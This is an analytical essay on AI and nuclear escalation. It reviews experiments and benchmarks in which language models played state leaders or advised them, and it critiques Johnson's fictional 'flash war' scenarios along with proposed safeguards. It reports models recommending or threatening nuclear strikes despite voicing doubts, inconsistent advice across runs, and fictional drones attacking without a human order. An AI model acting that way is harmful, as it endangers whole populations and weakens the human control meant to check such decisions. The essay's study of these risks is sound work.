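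The models also had trouble acting on the doubts in their reasoning. In one game, Claude's reasoning included the statement that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", yet it threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. In the chicken example, admitting doubt protected leaders only because they then became more cautious.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves, but boldness often won games. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game it played against another model, but won 75% of its games with deadlines. This is weak evidence that brinkmanship works, because every game had a winner under Payne's rules, even those that ended in all-out nuclear war.

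The experiment has other limits. The models played leaders rather than advising them, so the results do not show how a human leader would respond to a model's advice. Payne tied the deadlines to particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, and acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Developers have since released newer models.

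*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing AI as an adviser. The researchers asked eight models to recommend what a real country should do in 151 scenarios written by two international relations experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the choices were no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts, then put each one to every model five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

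Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of escalation responses recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended actual nuclear use less than 2% of the time. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so its readiness to use nuclear weapons in Payne's deadline games was not a fixed trait. A single multiple-choice question puts much less pressure on a model than a long contest it is about to lose. A model that gives restrained advice at the start of a crisis might therefore give different advice after many rounds.

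The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in nuclear strategy. Three models, including GPT-5.2, recommended nuclear options more often when the prompt described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Jensen and colleagues have no answers from human experts for comparison, so they cannot say whether the models are more or less cautious than the people they might advise.

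The models often answered the same escalation prompt differently from one run to the next. A model's five answers all matched only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked once would see a single recommendation with a short rationale and no sign that the next answer might be different. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but consistent answers would not make the advice safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

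## How does a war begin in AI and the Bomb and Johnson's other scenarios?

The war that opens Johnson's book begins with a collision at sea. Less than 90 minutes later, software recommends that the United States use nuclear weapons against China, and the exchange that follows kills millions of people. Johnson's later essay on brinkmanship names likely flashpoints but does not narrate a crisis in any of them. It ends by calling for "robust falsifiable counterfactuals" to make up for the lack of evidence. His own scenarios are in the book and in two articles, from 2022 and 2024.

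In *AI and the Bomb*, Johnson (2023) asks whether AI will make accidental nuclear war more likely. The book has chapters on strategic stability (a situation in which no nuclear power feels pressure to strike first), deterrence, inadvertent escalation, the "AI-security dilemma" and catalytic war. In the chapter on inadvertent escalation, Johnson revisits the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder", which ranks the steps between a crisis and all-out nuclear war. He argues that AI adds new rungs and shortcuts, so a state may misjudge which rung its rival is on.

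A security dilemma arises when one state arms to defend itself and makes others feel less safe. Johnson thinks AI makes this worse because breakthroughs may come so quickly that states hurry to be first. Civilian technology, such as communication satellites, can also have military uses that alarm a rival, and the companies behind it respond more to markets than to governments. *AI and the Bomb* is mainly about how AI could lead to a war that nobody wanted. In the essay, Johnson adds Schelling's question of whether a state can still benefit from the fear of such a war.

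Reviewers mostly admired the book. *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review in Arms Control Today, called it the most important book of recent years about preventing nuclear war. Abbas Hadir, a graduate student, was also favorable in Modern Diplomacy's *AI and the Bomb* (2024), but complained that Johnson sometimes lacks precise evidence and covers only the threats, which some readers may find too bleak. The complaint about evidence is stronger, because Johnson does discuss benefits. Stratheia's *Book Review AI and the Bomb* lists several of Johnson's ideas for using AI to reduce risk, such as gathering intelligence and designing war games.

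### The 2025 "flash war"

Johnson published a version of the book's opening story a year earlier, in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022). It is set in 2025, when tension over Taiwan is high and disinformation is making it worse. The United States rushes a prototype called the Strategic Prediction & Recommendation System (SPRS) into service before testing is finished. China, afraid of falling behind, fields a similar adviser, the Strategic & Intelligence Advisory System (SIAS). The crisis begins the morning after Taiwan's president hosts a delegation from Washington.

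| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese coast guard boat hits and sinks an uncrewed Chinese vessel that is spying in Taiwan's waters |
| 06:50 | Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations inflame the incident beyond what Beijing can contain |
| 07:15 | Cyber intrusions against American and Taiwanese forces surge, and China's mobile nuclear missile launchers make suspicious movements |
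| 07:20 | SPRS identifies a major threat and recommends a show of force |
| 07:25 | The White House authorizes an uncrewed strategic bomber to fly over the Taiwan Strait |
| 07:35–07:40 | SIAS detects busier American military communications and raises its estimate of the threat of a US first strike |
| 07:45 | SIAS advises a limited conventional strike on American forces in the Pacific, including Guam |
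| 07:50 | Chinese military leaders authorize the strike |
| 07:55 | SPRS warns of the attack and recommends a limited nuclear strike to make China call it off |

People authorize every attack in this story. The White House orders the bomber flight, Chinese military leaders order the strike on Guam, and political leaders in both capitals approve the nuclear exchange. Stratheia's reviewer misreads the story as one in which AI makes fully autonomous decisions. Johnson's fictional investigators even take comfort that neither side used fully autonomous weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that for real governments, using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision. Some nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of launches, but those promises would not have prevented the war in Johnson's story.

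However, the people have very little time. The White House acts five minutes after SPRS recommends a show of force, and Chinese leaders act five minutes after SIAS advises an attack. The American show of force also leads SIAS to predict an attack, and the Chinese strike that SIAS then recommends prompts SPRS to recommend nuclear weapons. Afterward, nobody can work out exactly what went wrong, because the designers cannot fully explain the systems' reasoning and the users kept no adequate logs.

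### Problems with the story

Johnson dates the nuclear exchange to 12 December 2025 but the collision and everything after it to 14 June. The dates cannot both be right, because the fighting lasts only a few hours. December fits better, since the two systems enter service after advances that Johnson places in late 2025. The inconsistency does not affect his argument.

A more serious problem is that SPRS recommends a nuclear strike, though Johnson describes it as a tool for "non-lethal activities" such as logistics and energy management. Armed forces might well use a helpful system for more than its original purpose, but Johnson doesn't show this happening, and the plot depends on it. Somebody would have had to give SPRS information about nuclear options, and the president's advisers would have had to take a logistics tool's advice on nuclear war seriously.

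Johnson also skips the most important human decision. SPRS recommends a nuclear strike at 07:55, and by the next sentence the exchange is over. He does not explain why the president agreed, whether anyone objected, or why China responded with nuclear weapons. Pauly and McDermott's criticism of Schelling, that a leader must still decide how to respond when things go wrong, applies here too.

The story is also a weak example of chicken. The bomber flight is a show of force, but neither government makes a demand or offers a concession. Chinese leaders attack because they expect the United States to disarm them. This is pre-emption, which Schelling explained through the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side may strike because it thinks the other is about to. In his essay, Johnson mentions this idea only in passing.

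AI could make pre-emption more likely either by exaggerating the chance of an attack, as SIAS does, or by making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 points if its rival strikes first, 60 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if neither attacks. Striking first is better only if the chance of an attack is above 60%. If its nuclear forces were so hard to destroy that striking first would reduce its loss only from 100 to 95, that chance would have to be above 95%.

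The flash war does illustrate one of Johnson's points about brinkmanship. Only 25 minutes pass between the order for the bomber flight and the Chinese order to attack. Even if the flight had frightened Beijing into offering a concession, the two governments would have struggled to agree on one in that time.

### Two wars in 2030

In his 2024 article, Johnson moved the flash war to 2030 and changed little else. Taiwan has a different president, and the disinformation now includes "story weapons", autonomous systems that create hostile narratives. Johnson kept the contradictory dates and the description of SPRS as non-lethal.

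This time Johnson lists his assumptions, and two of them fit the plot badly. He assumes that both countries have put strategic AI into their nuclear command networks. This would explain why SPRS can give nuclear advice, but it contradicts the system's non-lethal purpose. He also assumes that China has rapidly expanded its nuclear forces and that the United States accepts "mutual vulnerability", meaning neither country could escape the other's retaliation. China would then have less reason to fear a disarming strike, yet its leaders attack because they fear one.

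In the article's second scenario, an ailing Xi Jinping invades Taiwan in 2030 to secure his legacy. Chinese underwater vehicles alert a swarm of drones to a nearby American aircraft carrier and its escorts. The drones are low on power and out of contact with their commanders, so they attack without a human order and cripple the carrier.

The Pentagon sends a B-21 bomber, with an AI co-pilot and a swarm of escort drones, to strike the naval base on Hainan Island that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. Washington intends a limited conventional response, but Beijing sees it as an attempt to destroy its sea-based deterrent. China strikes American forces and bases in Japan and Guam with conventional weapons. It also sets off a nuclear device at high altitude off Hawaii to disable electronics on nearby ships and aircraft with an electromagnetic pulse. Neither side can convince the other that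 it intended only limited action.

This scenario is a clearer case of inadvertent escalation than the flash war, and the only one of the two in which machines attack without a human order. But much of the story would be the same without AI. A Chinese submarine crew could have crippled the carrier, and a bomber without an AI co-pilot could have struck the same base. China would have had the same reason to fear for its submarines. AI matters more in the flash war, where the two advisory systems cause most of the misjudgments.

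Johnson cites a war game about Taiwan that gives some support to the end of the second scenario. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, ran the game in 2022. Its organizers found that escalation could quickly get out of control as each side crossed red lines it did not know about. They also concluded that China might stage a limited nuclear demonstration, despite its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

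### Can fiction support a theory?

Johnson uses the 2030 scenarios to compare two versions of the "stability–instability paradox", which the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in 1961. According to the paradox, the better nuclear forces deter all-out war, the more likely smaller conflicts become. In the "red-line" model, mutual fear of nuclear war limits escalation, so states feel safe fighting below that limit, and the chance that a small conflict will cause all-out nuclear war is negligible. In the "brinkmanship" model, there is no reliable limit, so nobody can remove that risk, and states accept the risk of losing control because it may win them concessions.

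Johnson says his scenarios "illustrate" rather than predict, and he admits that this kind of fiction uses "non-falsifiable hypotheses", which no evidence could prove wrong. Yet he concludes that the article "finds support" for the brinkmanship model and that the scenarios add to the evidence about the paradox. This claims too much, since Johnson chose to end both stories in nuclear use. In a footnote to the flash war scenario, he acknowledges that commanders might instead have gained time and avoided the exchange, which would have fit the red-line model better.

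The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes a better outcome from similar technology, in which nuclear powers use AI throughout their command systems but remain stable because they regulate it carefully, keep humans involved and cooperate on other matters. This scenario is no better as evidence than Johnson's, since both are imagined.

The plots also fit only loosely with the brinkmanship model, in which leaders accept a risk to win concessions. Xi could just as easily be invading because he wrongly believes in the red-line model's ceiling. At most, the stories show how a small conflict could become nuclear, but not why leaders would start one.

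A plausible story can challenge the belief that a nuclear stalemate makes small conflicts safe, and it can draw attention to a weakness that planners have missed. But it cannot show how often that weakness would lead to war, and Johnson's thesis depends on how large the risk is compared with the gains from brinkmanship. Extra detail can also make a story more convincing while making it less probable. If a war requires seven steps and each has an 80% chance of following the last, the whole sequence has about a 21% chance. At 50% a step, the chance is below 1%. Many other sequences could also lead to war, so a low probability for one does not mean the overall risk is low.

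Johnson recognizes that fiction can influence policy anyway. He notes that American think tanks used *Ghost Fleet*, a novel about a future war, to argue for speeding up President Obama's "pivot" to Asia.

### Who would take the gamble?

Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a government is more likely to use AI recklessly if it doubts that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike. A state confident that it can retaliate has little reason to accept a faster but less reliable system. Horowitz thinks highly vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, would find automation more tempting than the United States does. Russia may also be more willing to take risks, because it considers its conventional forces weaker than America's. Horowitz adds that authoritarian leaders who distrust their own soldiers may want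 fewer people involved in a launch.

AI could weaken a state's confidence in its forces. Drones could watch mobile missile launchers, for instance, and sensors in narrow waters could detect passing submarines. But Horowitz doubts that this would make a disarming strike practical. An attacker would need to track launchers across a large country at once and hit them before they moved. Underwater drones have limited power and difficulty communicating.

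Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that governments would rush systems like SPRS and SIAS into service. Armed forces want their systems to work, and the difficulty of testing AI thoroughly is already a major obstacle to the American military adopting it. He accepts that mistakes are most likely early on, when people think a technology works better than it does. Later, they may trust it too little and ignore a system that has correctly identified a false alarm.

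Horowitz has no more data than Johnson, and he says it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. But his argument gives a reason to expect countries to behave differently. If he is right, reckless use of nuclear AI is more likely on the Korean Peninsula than in the Taiwan Strait, unless China doubts that its forces would survive an attack.

War games offer better evidence about fear and pre-emption, because the players choose what happens. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports that the games about cyber weaknesses Schwartz and Horowitz cite had 580 players. Schneider told The Record that she generally divides people into groups of four to six, gives them roles such as head of state, and has them discuss what to do. The researchers wanted to know whether uncertainty about technology would make players strike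 early or hold back. They also tested whether certainty would encourage attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces.

The main danger was players' overconfidence in their ability to exploit an opponent's cyber weaknesses. A secondary danger was that players with vulnerable systems might automate launches or delegate launch authority in advance. Cyber weaknesses did not give players an immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first.

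These findings count somewhat against the flash war scenario, in which cyber intrusions and uncertainty help frighten leaders into attacking. They do not rule it out, because China's first strike in the story is conventional and the games were about cyber weaknesses rather than AI advice. The findings fit better with Johnson's other concerns, about overconfident leaders and automated launches.

The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for more experimental war games about AI and nuclear escalation. Researchers could use such games to test the flash war scenario by giving some groups an AI adviser that warns of an imminent attack, giving other groups the same information without the adviser, and comparing how many of each decide to strike.

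### Would Johnson's remedies have stopped the flash war?

Johnson ends the 2022 article with three principles. Nuclear weapon systems should be as simple as possible and able to withstand both traditional and digital threats. States should also separate nuclear weapons from conventional forces and their command networks, both physically and in doctrine. He thinks this separation would "likely rule out" dual-use systems like the ones in the flash war.

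Separation might have prevented the recommendation at 07:55, because a system confined to conventional operations would have had no nuclear options to suggest. But by then Chinese leaders had already ordered the strike on Guam because they feared that the United States was about to disarm them. Separate computer networks would not have removed that fear if American conventional weapons could still reach China's nuclear forces. Human advisers might also have recommended a limited nuclear strike after an attack on Guam. Separation would have made nuclear use less likely, but it probably would not have prevented a war.

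It might have helped more in the second scenario if it had covered bases and targets as well as computers. If China had based only nuclear-armed submarines at Hainan, and the United States had ruled out conventional attacks on nuclear forces, the Pentagon would have had good reason to choose another target.

The design of a separate network would matter too. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that entangled and complex networks raise the risk of inadvertent escalation, which supports Johnson's proposal. But she also argues that highly centralized command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A network for nuclear forces alone could have this problem if all its orders passed through a few nodes.

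Johnson's other proposals, made at a seminar described in *Risky Business* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, include authentication codes for command systems, better protection against cyberattacks, and talks that might lead to arms control for AI. Authentication codes would not have stopped the flash war, because the leaders' orders were genuine. Better cyber defenses might have helped, since a surge of intrusions was among the events just before SPRS's first warning. According to the Arms Control Today review, Johnson also suggests banning AI enhancements to nuclear deterrence capabilities as a possible first step. Such a ban might not have covered SPRS, because it was officially for non-lethal work.

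Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modeled on a Cold War one between the United States and the Soviet Union about incidents at sea. Governments would share information about these systems so that an accident would look less like an attack. Such an agreement could have helped after the collision at 06:30, but the boat belonged to Taiwan, and China would be unlikely to sign an agreement that included Taiwan.

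None of these measures would necessarily have given the leaders more time. A rule requiring people to check a system's warning against independent evidence before acting on it could have interrupted the crisis at 07:20 and again at 07:45. But waiting is dangerous if an attack really is coming, so a government would be more likely to follow the rule if it trusted its forces to survive a first strike.
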